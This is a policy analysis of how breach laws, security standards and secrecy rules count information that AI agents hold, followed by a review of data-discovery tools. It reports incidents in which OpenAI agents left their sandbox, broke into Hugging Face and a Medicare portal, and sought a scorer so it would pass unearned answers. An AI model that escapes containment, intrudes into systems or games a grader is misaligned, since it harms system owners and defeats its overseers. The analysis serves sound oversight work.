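Australia already has a breach-reporting law, the notifiable data breaches scheme in its Privacy Act. An organisation under the scheme must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected when somebody gains unauthorised access to personal information it holds, if the breach is likely to cause any of those people serious harm and the organisation has not managed to prevent that harm. An organisation that only suspects such a breach has 30 days to assess it.

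On the published facts, the scheme did not apply to the Medicare incident, because the agent obtained no personal information. Even if the agent had read patient records, OpenAI would have had no duty to report it, because the scheme binds only the organisation whose information an intruder has reached. That organisation was Services Australia, which had not noticed the break-in, although OpenAI knew of it from August. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that disclosing such incidents is currently up to the AI companies, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty.

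### What a personal-information threshold leaves out

Prompt notice would have been especially useful in this case, because the owner of a server can repair a flaw as soon as it learns of one. Telling a patient that a stranger has read her diagnosis may help her guard against fraud, but it does not make the diagnosis secret again. Services Australia had not heard of the flaw, so the portal probably remained open to the same attack for nearly three months. OpenAI's security team knew about the incident for at least 29 days of that time. A notification law triggered only by personal information therefore omits knowledge of security flaws, even though early notice can remove nearly all the danger from it.

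The threshold also affects how people judge the size of an incident. Beside its report, Cyprus Mail printed a list of earlier Australian breaches, nearly all measured by the number of people affected. The list included 9.5 million customers of the telephone company Optus, about 9.7 million customers of the health insurer Medibank, and 12.9 million people in the records of the prescription service MediSecure. The Medicare incident scores zero by that measure, and would still do so if the server had given access to half the government's network.

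The threshold is reasonable where the valuable system also holds personal data. Important systems usually do, so a serious intrusion will often trigger a privacy law anyway. An intruder who uses a stolen machine key to open a customer database, for example, has accessed personal information, whatever the legal status of the key. A narrow duty also spares the regulator thousands of reports about trivial flaws. But the threshold doesn't cover an intrusion into a statistics portal that has no individual records, and it could easily miss one into a factory's control system or a store of software packages.

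The Australian government has since moved towards a different trigger for reporting. It commissioned a rapid review of the incident and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but it did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). There is therefore no public official finding on what the agent obtained. Recommendation 3 asks the government to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety matters, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Recommendation 4 adds near misses and suggests legal protection for developers that disclose them.

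A duty of this kind would probably have covered the Medicare incident, because it depends on what the agent did, not on whose information it read. But recommendation 3 does not make clear what a report must contain, so a developer could truthfully report that its agent had entered a portal without listing the settings, file names and flaw the agent found there.

The duty is not yet in force. Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall* says the bill is expected to reach parliament in early 2027. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the length of the reporting period is unclear.

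HeadTopics also says, without enough evidence, that the agent broke no current law. The Australian Federal Police had told a parliamentary inquiry only that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Cyprus Mail that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing criminal laws against unauthorised intrusion.

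### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents in the July incident obtained much more. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's controls for keeping the agents off the internet failed, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

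The agents shared what they found on an improvised message board. Two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, identified 1,200 agents that had used the board and found that 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The entries below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| What the agents obtained | Personal-data inventory | Holdings inventory |
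|---|---|---|
| User credentials | "Users' login details" | 14 credentials, from a public dataset; copied to the message board |
| Production credentials | No entry, unless a key belongs to a named employee | Keys to the company's private network, cloud accounts, code stores and messaging platform |
| Private code repositories | "Developers' names and e-mail addresses" | Four repositories, probably both trade secrets and security architecture details |
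| Private datasets | Depends on their contents | A small number of rows, ten of them from a model-evaluation dataset; test files of 16 MB and 731 MB |
| Details of servers and networks | No entry | Security architecture details, including a list of about 54 destinations in a cluster-management tool |
| Knowledge of flaws | No entry | One entry per flaw, in Hugging Face's systems and in a software-package service that OpenAI hosted |

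In this incident, a personal-data inventory would include user credentials, which normally relate to a person, and code repositories, which usually record who wrote each change. The agents also accessed the company's messaging platform, so the inventory would include "staff correspondence" if they read any messages there. Someone who saw only these entries would picture a modest leak of names and logins, because the inventory would not show that the agents ran code on 41 production workers (the units that process datasets for Hugging Face's users) and gained administrator-level access to some of the company's clusters (groups of machines managed together).

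Counts in the holdings inventory also need care, because credentials differ widely in the access they give. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials that let it read information about a single machine and its workload, and the system refused its requests for broader access. Another agent used a different credential to get administrator-level, read-only access to a whole cluster. An inventory entry of "production credentials: 2" would hide this difference. Entries would be more useful if each named the account and its permissions.

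The 14 user credentials do not fit the definition of strategic information, because anyone could have found them in a public dataset. Evidently few people had, or at least nobody had cancelled them all, since the agent confirmed that their accounts could still write to Hugging Face's platform. Stray credentials are harder to look up than published flaws, and they work until somebody cancels them. An inventory should therefore list every working credential an agent holds, including those it found in public.

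### Holdings that outlasted the agents

The July incident shows why an agent's inventory needs a location field, which an Article 30 record lacks. Much of what the agents had gathered was no longer with the agents that found it. Some was on the message board, and some was in an account on an outside storage platform. The account belonged to one of the platform's users, and the agents had entered it with a publicly exposed credential. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the platform itself.

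Earlier agents had also left signing-key material in the cache of OpenAI's package service. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found it and used it to regain administrator access to the service. An inventory based on the contexts of the agents then running would have missed the key until one of them opened the file.

Even a late and partial list of what the agents held was useful. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI contacted it the next day only as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff went through files from the outside storage account, found Hugging Face credentials and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in its own investigation. This match, together with traces of OpenAI's package service in Hugging Face's findings, indicated that the two companies were investigating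 the same incident. If OpenAI had regularly checked what its agents had stored, it might have made the connection a week earlier.

### Credentials, flaws and the agents' goal

The intrusion fits the narrower claim that working credentials and unpatched flaws give the most power to an agent that can run code. The agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI describes them using credentials and flaws to advance, and does not mention anyone being tricked or threatened.

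It is only weak support, because the conditions favoured that result. ExploitGym tests the exploitation of flaws, so agents working on it would look for more flaws. The agents also had no purchasing mailbox and no payments clerk to write to. The 14 user credentials were probably personal data as well, so the incident does not cleanly separate personal from strategic information.

The agents' aim complicates any fixed list of categories. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answer to any task before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had not earned. A description of a scorer may be the most useful document an agent under test could find, though it is of little use to a burglar or a rival pump maker and is neither a credential nor a flaw in the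 usual sense. An inventory that looked only for trade secrets, security details, flaws and plans could easily miss it.

### The reliability of the accounts

Most public information about both incidents comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how they look. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report on the July incident omits the prompt that the agents received. METR and Redwood Research provide an outside check, but OpenAI commissioned their analysis, limited it to 7–13 July and supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts. Hugging Face published its own post-mortem on 29 July, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. The matching credentials link the two companies' accounts on one important point.

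There is less outside evidence about the Medicare portal because the government has not released the review's findings. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to personal information, but that could reflect either a thorough search or poor logs. Marles gave a better reason to believe that none was accessed when he said the portal held only aggregate data, with no individual claims or medical histories.

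Neither incident involved a product that customers were using. OpenAI says that the models in the July incident ran without the safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that it applies to deployed models, and that its production guardrails would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Companies that buy agents can take some comfort from that, but less from the Medicare case, because that agent was doing ordinary research into public spending, which is much closer to what the pump maker asks of its agent than a hacking test is.

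The incidents are also very weak evidence of how often agents acquire strategic information. Both came to light because an agent entered somebody else's system, and OpenAI found the Medicare case only by searching billions of runs. An agent that reads a network diagram on a shared drive and then finishes its task normally gives nobody a reason to investigate.

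## Do security and secrecy rules already count this information?

Besides data-protection law, security standards, EU cybersecurity laws, US rules on sensitive government documents and trade-secret law also give organisations reasons to list what they hold. A network diagram missing from an Article 30 record may well appear on one of these other lists. How much such omissions matter depends on who has to keep each list, what goes on it, and whether it covers everything an agent holds or only what the organisation owns.

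### Asset inventories in security standards

ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known international standard for managing information security. Companies adopt it by choice, often because customers want to see a certificate. Control 5.9 of the 2022 edition requires an inventory of information and associated assets, including their owners. AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.5.9*, a guide to the control, includes databases, data files, contracts and documentation in that inventory. A company may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

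Control 5.9 covers more than personal data. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), an identical Indian edition of the companion standard ISO/IEC 27002, defines an asset as anything that has value to the organisation. If the pump maker followed the standard, its inventory might contain the line "engineering drawings; shared drive; head of design" and another for tender prices, assigned to the sales director. So the simplest claim, that nobody counts strategic information, is wrong for any company that applies this standard well.

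The inventory could also be much vaguer. The guidance allows several separate lists, calls for locations only "as appropriate" and leaves the level of detail to the organisation. If the pump maker wrote only "shared drive; IT manager", an auditor might accept the entry, but it wouldn't show that the agent can read the bid prices. The guidance also accepts that organisations cannot always document short-lived assets, giving the example of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that may exist for only a few minutes. An agent's context can be just as short-lived, so a company could reasonably leave it out.

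A larger problem for agents is the definition of an asset. The production keys that OpenAI's agents took in July were valuable to Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI would have considered them an OpenAI asset, so even a perfect ISO inventory there would probably have omitted them.

Under the standard's control 5.11, departing staff return the organisation's assets, and the organisation should document and pass on any knowledge they have that is important to its operations. But the standard defines personnel as persons, and control 5.11 has no equivalent step for an agent whose memory files remain after its task ends.

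Version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST (2024), the US government's standards institute, covers similar topics. It lists outcomes that organisations can reach by any means they choose. The Framework is voluntary for private companies unless a government mandates it, as a 2017 executive order did for US federal agencies. NIST intends it to apply to AI systems as well as ordinary computers.

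Under outcome ID.AM-07, an organisation keeps an inventory of data of the types it has designated, with descriptive metadata. NIST's online examples of these types include intellectual property and operational technology data (data from industrial equipment such as the casting line), as well as personal and health information. NIST also gives the example of continually searching for new instances of the designated types. Such a search could find copies that an agent had made, if it covered the agent's storage.

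Other outcomes cover more of the strategic categories. An organisation records the vulnerabilities in its own assets under ID.RA-01 and maintains a map of its authorised network communication and data flows under ID.AM-03. A company that achieved all three outcomes would have a list of its designs, a list of its vulnerabilities and a map of its network. Operational plans have no outcome of their own, so they would be listed only if somebody designated them.

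### Location records and an agent's access

NIST also publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of detailed controls that US federal agencies have to apply to their computer systems and that anyone else may use. It treats personal information differently from everything else. Control PM-5(1), which myctrl.tools' *PM-5(1) Inventory Of Personally Identifiable Information* reproduces, requires an inventory of all systems, applications and projects that process personally identifiable information, roughly the US equivalent of personal data. Control CM-13 requires a map of what those systems do with it, from collection to disposal. An agency that applies these controls has to track personal information even if it thinks the information isn't worth tracking.

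Control CM-12, on the location of information, has a blank where the agency fills in the kinds of information it wants to track. The agency then has to document which parts of its systems store and process that information, which users have access to those parts, and any later change of location. One agency might write "network diagrams and unpatched flaws" in the blank, and another only "tax records".

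Open Security Architecture's *CM-12 Information Location* matches CM-12 to ISO control 5.9 and outcome ID.AM-07. The match is loose because, of the three, only CM-12 explicitly requires a record of who has access. According to Open Security Architecture, NIST's standard control sets for moderate- and high-impact systems, but not low-impact ones, include an add-on to CM-12 that requires automated tools for finding the information.

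CM-12 suits agents better than the ISO inventory does in one respect, because NIST's definition of a system user includes a process that acts on a person's behalf. An agent with its own access would therefore count as a user, whereas ISO/IEC 27002 defines a user as a person or an organisation.

CM-12 is the closest of these controls to a holdings inventory, because an organisation can read its records in reverse. Write L for the set of pairs (i, s) in which system s stores item i, and R for the set of pairs (u, s) in which user u has access to system s. Then the items within reach of agent a are

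H(a) = { i : for some s, (i, s) is in L and (a, s) is in R }.

In the pump maker's case, L would list the drawings, the network diagram and the bid prices on the shared drive, the supplier contracts in a database, and the payroll on a third system. The agent has access to the drive and the database, so H(a) contains the first four items but not the payroll. Once L and R exist, any database program can produce this list in a moment.

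But H(a) misses any kind of information that the company did not write in the blank, and anything the agent brought in from outside. It also becomes inaccurate when the agent copies the bid prices into a memory file. CM-12 requires the organisation to document changes of location, which is manageable when people move a database twice a year but harder when an agent may copy the same passage into several files in an afternoon.

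### NIS2 and DORA

Some EU companies have a legal duty to manage their information assets. The NIS2 directive of 2022 applies mainly to medium-sized and larger organisations in 18 sectors, from energy to food. It lists machinery manufacturing, so it would probably cover the pump maker. Article 21 requires these organisations to take measures against cyber risks, including asset management, but the directive does not specify what an inventory must contain.

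In 2024 the European Commission set detailed rules for certain digital businesses, including cloud providers and companies that manage other companies' computer systems. These businesses must keep a complete, accurate and up-to-date inventory of their assets, including their operations and services and the systems and associated assets that support them. They must also classify all their assets, including information, by the protection each one needs.

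The firm that hosts the pump maker's agent may well be one of these businesses. If so, its inventory would list the servers that run the agent and the storage service that keeps the agent's memory files, but not the customer's drawings and bid prices inside those files. Most customers would also be alarmed if the host opened their files to classify them.

DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It has the broadest definition of the laws discussed here, under which an information asset is a collection of information, tangible or intangible, that is worth protecting. Article 8 requires the companies to identify all such assets, map the ones they consider critical and the links between them, and update their inventories periodically and whenever there is a major change.

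A bank's lending models, merger plans and network diagrams are all worth protecting, and the law doesn't let the bank track only one kind. But the bank can list a whole database as a single collection, which is too coarse to show what an agent has read. Article 8 also centres on assets that support the bank's own business. If the bank's agent found another company's password on the internet, the password would be worth protecting for that company's sake, but it wouldn't support any of the bank's functions.

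### The CUI Registry

An executive order of November 2010 created a single US programme for controlled unclassified information (CUI), replacing federal agencies' own systems for marking sensitive but unclassified information. CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The National Archives' *CUI Registry*, the official list of CUI categories, has more than a hundred entries, so it is probably the fullest public list of strategic kinds of information.

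The Registry has categories for nearly everything that an Article 30 record omits. Its categories for business information and patent applications correspond to trade secrets. The vulnerability category could cover both the network diagram and the tester's report, and the guards' rota at a federal building might belong under physical security. Operations security, the closest match to operational plans, became a full category in April 2020. The Registry also lists health and genetic information, which is evidence that one scheme can cover both personal and strategic information.

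The Registry last logged a change in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The log shows no new category for the inner workings of AI systems or of the tests that developers run on them, so the description of an automatic scorer that OpenAI's agents sought in July would have no obvious place. The pump maker's bid to a private water company would have no obvious place either, because the programme covers only information that the government holds, or that others hold or create on its behalf.

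The Registry lists categories, and no agency has to list every document that falls into them. A notice of 2 September 2026 from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that runs the programme, requires agencies to mark CUI consistently in documents, e-mails, electronic files and metadata, to train staff, and to protect the information according to its sensitivity (ISOO, 2026). Agencies inspect their own programmes every year and report problems and misuse to ISOO. None of these elements is an inventory of individual items, and the notice binds the public only through a law, a regulation or a contract.

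An agency could base a count on markings, since it can search an agent's files for marked documents. ISOO also requires a date or an event after which each item stops being CUI. Such an expiry date would suit bid prices and maintenance plans.

The count would still miss some documents because not all CUI has to be marked. Under the restated waiver rules summarized by ISOO (2026), an agency may waive some marking of older material and of material that stays inside the agency, and it may obtain a further waiver in urgent circumstances. Unmarked CUI is thus most likely to be on an agency's internal systems, where the agency's own agent would be working.

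ISOO now issues guidance on classified information and CUI in a single series of notices because, it said in June, both have national security implications (ISOO, 2026). In the year's first notice, on AI, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering classified information or CUI into any AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment that does not meet the standards for protecting such information.

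This strict rule prevents some problems that an inventory would only record, because an agent cannot take information it never receives. But the rule covers only what staff enter. Agents often fetch documents themselves, and an employee who connects one to a shared drive might not think of that as entering anything. The notice reminds agencies that their other rules on protecting and sharing CUI still apply, but it does not require them to record what an approved system later reads or stores.

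The notice also leaves unclear whether the prohibition covers "asymmetric" AI systems, which take in outside information, such as public web data, but do not pass on what their users provide. The notice describes these systems as common in regulated settings. A system that reads the live web is connected to the internet, so on a literal reading the prohibition covers it. ISOO advises agencies to involve their information and security chiefs in deciding what a given system may receive, and agencies will probably reach different answers.

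### The proposed rule for federal contractors

US defence contractors must already protect CUI, but many suppliers to civilian agencies have no such duty. On 23 June 2026 the council that writes federal procurement rules proposed a common framework for both groups, with comments due by 23 July. The proposal had no timetable for taking effect, according to *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), a note published on 16 July by the law firm Mayer Brown.

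For each contract likely to involve CUI, the agency would fill in a form listing the information the contractor will handle. If the pump maker won an order for a federal dam, the form might list drawings of the dam's control room. The company would have to protect those drawings and tell the agency within 72 hours of finding any other CUI with missing or wrong markings. The company would remain responsible for its own proposal and prices, so the form would not have to list them.

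The contractor's computer systems would also have to meet Revision 3 of a NIST standard for protecting CUI outside government. Revision 3 contains a narrower version of CM-12 that requires a contractor to document where CUI is and which parts of its systems store or process it. The original control has a blank for the information to be tracked, but this version specifies CUI, so the contractor could not choose to track something else. The current rule for defence contractors refers to Revision 2, which has no such control.

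After an incident, the contractor would have to list the CUI that an intruder accessed or could have accessed, build a timeline of user activity and identify the methods of access. Because the list includes everything the intruder could have accessed, it would come close to a full account of holdings. The contractor would have to produce it only after unauthorised access, disclosure, alteration or destruction, so an agent that read the dam drawings with permission would not trigger the requirement. The January 2025 draft also covered "suspected" incidents, but the council has since dropped them.

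The duty would fall on the organisation whose information was exposed, as it does under Australia's breach-reporting scheme. If OpenAI's agents had taken CUI from a contractor, this rule would not have required OpenAI to list what they took.

Outside checks on defence contractors are now weaker than planned. According to Mayer Brown, the Department of War suspended the next stage of a certification scheme on 13 July. That stage would have required many contractors to get independent certification from November. Contractors still have to assess themselves and report incidents.

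### Operations security

Operations security, or OPSEC, is a method for keeping an adversary from working out an organisation's plans. US military analysts developed it during the Vietnam War, after finding that the enemy was getting advance warning of air raids from routine signs such as flight notices and unencrypted radio traffic. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 requires OPSEC programmes across the federal executive branch, and contractors must have them where their contracts require it.

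The method starts with a list of critical information, the facts an adversary would need to act effectively against the organisation. Analysts then consider who the adversaries are and what they can observe, look for ways the critical facts might leak, estimate the risk and choose countermeasures. At the pump maker, the list would start with the tender price and the deadline if the adversary were a rival bidder, or with the hours when one guard covers the main gate if the adversary were a burglar.

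Unlike the asset inventories, OPSEC starts from what somebody else could do with the information. The example classification scheme in ISO/IEC 27002, by contrast, grades information by how much its disclosure would damage the organisation. The two approaches often agree, but some facts are trivial to their owner and useful to an opponent. The guards' rota has almost no business value, so it could easily be missing from an asset inventory and still be near the top of an OPSEC list.

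The method would also work with an AI agent as the adversary, though present OPSEC rules don't require this use. The company would list what the agent would need if it pursued a goal against the company's wishes, such as the credentials within its reach, the gaps in monitoring, and the plans for shutting it down or replacing it. Developers who test agents could make a similar list for their tests, with a description of the automatic scorer near the top.

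However, OPSEC lists are normally short and general. An entry such as "dates of maintenance on the monitoring system" names a kind of fact but does not show that the date appears in eleven e-mails and one agent's memory file. The list helps people decide what to look for, but they still have to search for where it is recorded.

### Reasonable measures and trade-secret inventories

Trade-secret law gives companies a financial reason to know what their secrets are. An owner who sues over a stolen secret must show that it took reasonable measures to protect the information. Neither the EU's 2016 directive nor the US federal statute of the same year requires those measures to include an inventory. Courts look at the circumstances, such as who had access and whether staff signed confidentiality agreements.

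An inventory helps because a company will find it hard to prove that it protected something it never identified. The owner also has to tell the court what the secret is. In California, anyone suing under the state's trade-secret law must describe the secret with reasonable particularity before demanding related evidence from the other side. This is much easier for a company with a dated list than for one that has to rely on its engineers' memories after the theft.

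Keeping a list has drawbacks. It costs money to maintain, and if a company sues over a recipe that isn't on the list, the defendant may ask in court why the company left it off. Small companies in particular may get more protection from locking the folder than from describing its contents.

Few companies keep an inventory of their trade secrets, according to a 2017 survey of more than 400 executives in five industries by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Yet 82% of the executives called trade secrets an important or essential part of their business. According to the heading of one finding, only a third of companies keep inventories of their secrets and have plans for responding to theft. The figure beneath it, 31%, is for procedures to respond to theft, and the firm's summary gives no separate figure for inventories. A third is therefore a rough estimate of the share that keep inventories, and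 it is based on executives' descriptions of their own companies.

Treasury & Risk, a trade magazine, quotes the report's advice that companies list their secrets, limit how many people know them and train their staff. The survey is nearly ten years old and predates companies' use of AI agents. Newer figures on the same question are scarce, so a third is not a reliable estimate of the present rate.

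AI agents may change what counts as reasonable. If an agent's memory and logs can cause a company's information to lose its secrecy, as the two lawyers from Venable argued, a court might one day expect the company to know which secrets its agents have stored. That would push companies to list at least the trade secrets each agent holds. The flaw in the supplier portal would probably still go unlisted, since few companies would go to court to defend a flaw as a trade secret.

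### EU rules on non-personal data

The EU also has laws on non-personal data, but they mainly cover moving and sharing it. The 2018 regulation that the Digital Omnibus would repeal stops member states from requiring companies to keep such data within their borders. It imposes no general duty on companies to list the data they hold.

The Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, comes closer to counting this information. It gives users of connected products, from cars to industrial machines, a right to the data those products generate. The pump maker's new pump would be such a product, because customers can adjust its speed remotely. Before a sale, the seller must tell the customer what type of data the pump can generate, in what format and roughly how much. The estimate of volume goes beyond what Article 30 requires.

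The Data Act also requires companies to identify some of their trade secrets. When a user requests data that contains trade secrets, the holder of the secrets must identify that data, including in the metadata, and agree on safeguards with the user. The pump maker might have to mark a set of vibration readings that would reveal how its control program works. This duty covers only data from the product and related services, not the pump's drawings or next year's prices. Its purpose is to give customers access to data, so it gives the company no reason to check what its own agents hold.

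### The part of the claim that survives

Together, these rules cover a company's own information better than information an agent obtains from somebody else. The table shows how they apply to four kinds of item, assuming the organisation is within each rule's scope.

| Rule | Own design secret | Flaw in own system | Own plan or price | Another company's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, control 5.9 | Yes, perhaps as part of a larger entry | Under a separate control | Yes, if staff recognise it as an asset | No |
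| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | If designated | Yes | If designated | No |
| NIST control CM-12 | If designated | If designated | If designated | No, unless designated |
| DORA, Article 8 | Yes, if it supports the business | Yes | Yes, if it supports the business | No |
| Proposed contractor rule | Only if it is CUI | Only if it is CUI | Only if it is CUI | No |
| OPSEC | If an adversary needs it | If an adversary needs it | If an adversary needs it | Rarely |
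| Data Act | Only within product data | No | No | No |

The claim that strategic information goes uncounted is too strong for the first three kinds of item. A bank under DORA, or a manufacturer that takes ISO/IEC 27001 seriously, probably lists much of its strategic information already. The claim holds better for organisations outside such schemes, and for operational plans everywhere except in OPSEC. The law is also stricter about personal data. A company that must keep an Article 30 record breaks the law if it leaves out its suppliers' correspondence, whereas omitting bid prices from an ISO inventory may only be a debatable judgment.

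Hardly any of these rules, though, would put another company's key on a list. They are written for owners who want to protect something, and the person who runs an agent doesn't own what the agent picks up elsewhere. An organisation could fill in the blank in CM-12 with "credentials belonging to others", but few would think of it.

How serious this is depends on what the agent can access. If the pump maker's agent can read only the company's own drive, mailbox and database, its holdings are largely a subset of what the company owns. A good asset inventory combined with access records would then describe them fairly well, apart from the agent's own notes and copies, and building a separate system from scratch would be wasteful. An agent that can browse the web and run code may acquire things that are on nobody's list, as OpenAI's agents did in both incidents, so its deployer would have to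 start from the agent's own files and logs.

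## Can strategic information be found in an agent's stores?

A deployer can search an agent's files and logs with data-discovery software, which many companies already run over their drives and mailboxes. The software checks each file for signs of sensitive content and reports what it found and where. It uses some mix of patterns, dictionaries, document fingerprints, labels and trained classifiers.

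Suppose the pump maker's agent keeps these notes in a memory file:

- Refund card, Weir Castings: 4000 0012 3456 7899
- Backup store key: AKIA7Q2M…
- Portal login is kestrel, same as last year
- Water company: we go in at 985
- Portal runs scripts sent in place of invoices
- Outlet vane angle 23.5 degrees, hub 31, shot-peen after second temper, polish by hand

The 985 is the company's next bid, in thousands of euros. The note on the vane angle comes word for word from the impeller drawing, which the company has marked confidential.

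### How discovery software reads the file

A pattern describes the form of a string, such as 16 digits in a row. Many credentials have a recognisable form too. *Argus* (2025), a paper on detecting leaked credentials, gives the example of keys for Amazon's cloud service that start with "AKIA".

Card numbers also contain a checksum, which lets software reject about nine-tenths of random 16-digit strings. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. The refund card gives 60, so it passes. Many bank account and national identity numbers also have checksums. For credentials with no fixed form, scanners often measure how random the characters look, but this can miss "kestrel" because it is an ordinary word.

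A dictionary is a list of words that suggest sensitive information, such as "password", "confidential" or the names of secret projects. The pump maker could add "vane angle" and find the note from the drawing. Adding "water company" would help little, because the phrase probably appears in hundreds of harmless e-mails.

Document fingerprints find copied text. In a simple version, the owner registers a confidential document, and the software cuts it into overlapping runs of five words and stores a short code for each run. It then looks for the same codes elsewhere. The note from the drawing has 14 words and therefore ten runs, all of which match. But if the agent had shortened "degrees" to "deg" and "second" to "2nd", none of the runs would have matched, because every run contains one of those two words.

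A label is a mark that the owner attaches to a file, such as "Confidential – Engineering". The drawing has one, but the memory file doesn't, because the agent created that file. Label rules may also not apply to the agent. According to Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture*, existing policies cover a new employee through group membership, but they don't cover a new agent until somebody adds it to each policy.

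A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled sensitive or harmless. It may be a language model or a simple program that weights words. It is the only method with a fair chance of recognising the bid.

| Note | Pattern | Dictionary | Fingerprint | Label | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | Yes | If it lists "card" | No | No | Probably |
| Backup key | Yes | If it lists "key" | No | No | Probably |
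| Portal login | No | If it lists "login" | No | No | Perhaps |
| Bid price | No | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Flaw in the portal | No | If it lists "scripts" | No | No | Perhaps |
| Line from the drawing | No | If it lists "vane angle" | Yes, while the wording is unchanged | No | Perhaps |

Card numbers and keys have fixed forms because computers have to check them, whereas people write plans and descriptions of flaws for other people, in whatever words they like.

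### Accuracy on credentials

Researchers usually report a scanner's recall, the share of real credentials it finds, and its precision, the share of its alerts that are real. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

Older scanners missed many credentials, raised many false alerts, or both. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) compared nine tools. GitHub's own scanner had the best precision, with 75% of its alerts correct, but it missed most of the credentials. Five others had a precision below 7%.

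Whether a pattern scanner finds a credential also depends on the surrounding text. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) placed generated credentials in different surroundings and ran three scanners on them, including Mishra's own. That scanner found more than 99% of them in ten kinds of surroundings but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, accepts only certain characters after a credential, and this defect affected six of the nine credential types it detects. Some of these failures are rare in practice, and Mishra estimates that one common format fails once in 64 cases. But an agent's notes probably surround credentials with more varied punctuation than program code does.

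Language models can remove many of the false alarms. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) started from 97,479 strings that 761 patterns had picked out of public code. About 15% (15,084) were real credentials. The researchers gave models each string with the code around it and asked whether it was a real credential. A small model trained for the task reached an F1 score of 98.5%, and GPT-4o, given a few examples in its prompt, reached 93.9%.

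The GPT-4o test used equal numbers of real and false strings, which inflates precision. If only 15% of the strings had been real, GPT-4o's precision would have been about 72% instead of 93% at the same error rates.

Issue reports, in which programmers describe faults to each other, resemble a memory file more closely because they mix prose with code and logs. Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs*, reached an F1 score of 94.5% on their own collection of reports and 81.6% on 178 further projects. None of the 50 practitioners they surveyed used an automated tool to look for credentials in such reports. Here too, the models judged only strings that had first matched a pattern. A login like "kestrel" might never have reached a model, so the published scores give little indication of how often such logins would be found.

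OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download, reads the whole text without a pattern stage. de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report that it found 97% of the credentials in a collection of program code, with a precision of 75%. In a separate test on invented sentences, it found 71% of credentials when a clue such as "my password is" came just before them and 36% when there was no clue. Seven of the filter's eight labels cover personal details such as names and phone numbers, and the eighth covers passwords and keys, so the filter is not designed to detect the bid price.

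Scanning an agent's notes alone would also miss credentials in its add-ons. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and found 520 with security issues. In 76.3% of cases, finding the problem required reading the description and the code together.

A credential that a scanner finds may no longer work. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 credentials in public settings files for connecting agents to tools, of which only 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. An inventory that treated them all alike would greatly overstate what their holders could do. The direct way to check a credential is to use it, but using another company's key may itself be an intrusion. Ahmed and colleagues avoided live checks for legal, ethical and security reasons. A deployer could test its own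 keys and mark everyone else's "untested".

### Accuracy on confidential text

Far less evidence exists on plans, designs and other confidential prose. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compared 48 patterns with several language models on 1,000 invented documents. The patterns classified 84% of the credential documents correctly and none of the 100 confidential ones. A language model that Dobrovolskyi trained for the task classified all 100 correctly.

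The tool's own author reported that perfect score. The confidential category also leans towards military and intelligence papers, and its typical contents include "top secret" markings, so it has little in common with a sales team's notes. The study's second test had no confidential category because it used documents from public collections, and confidential documents are by definition unpublished.

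Models without special training often recognised confidential documents but also flagged many harmless ones as sensitive. GPT-5 recognised all 100 confidential documents but flagged 49% of the 250 harmless ones. Claude Opus 4 recognised only 61 of the confidential documents and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. The specially trained model flagged 2% of the harmless ones. The commercial models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

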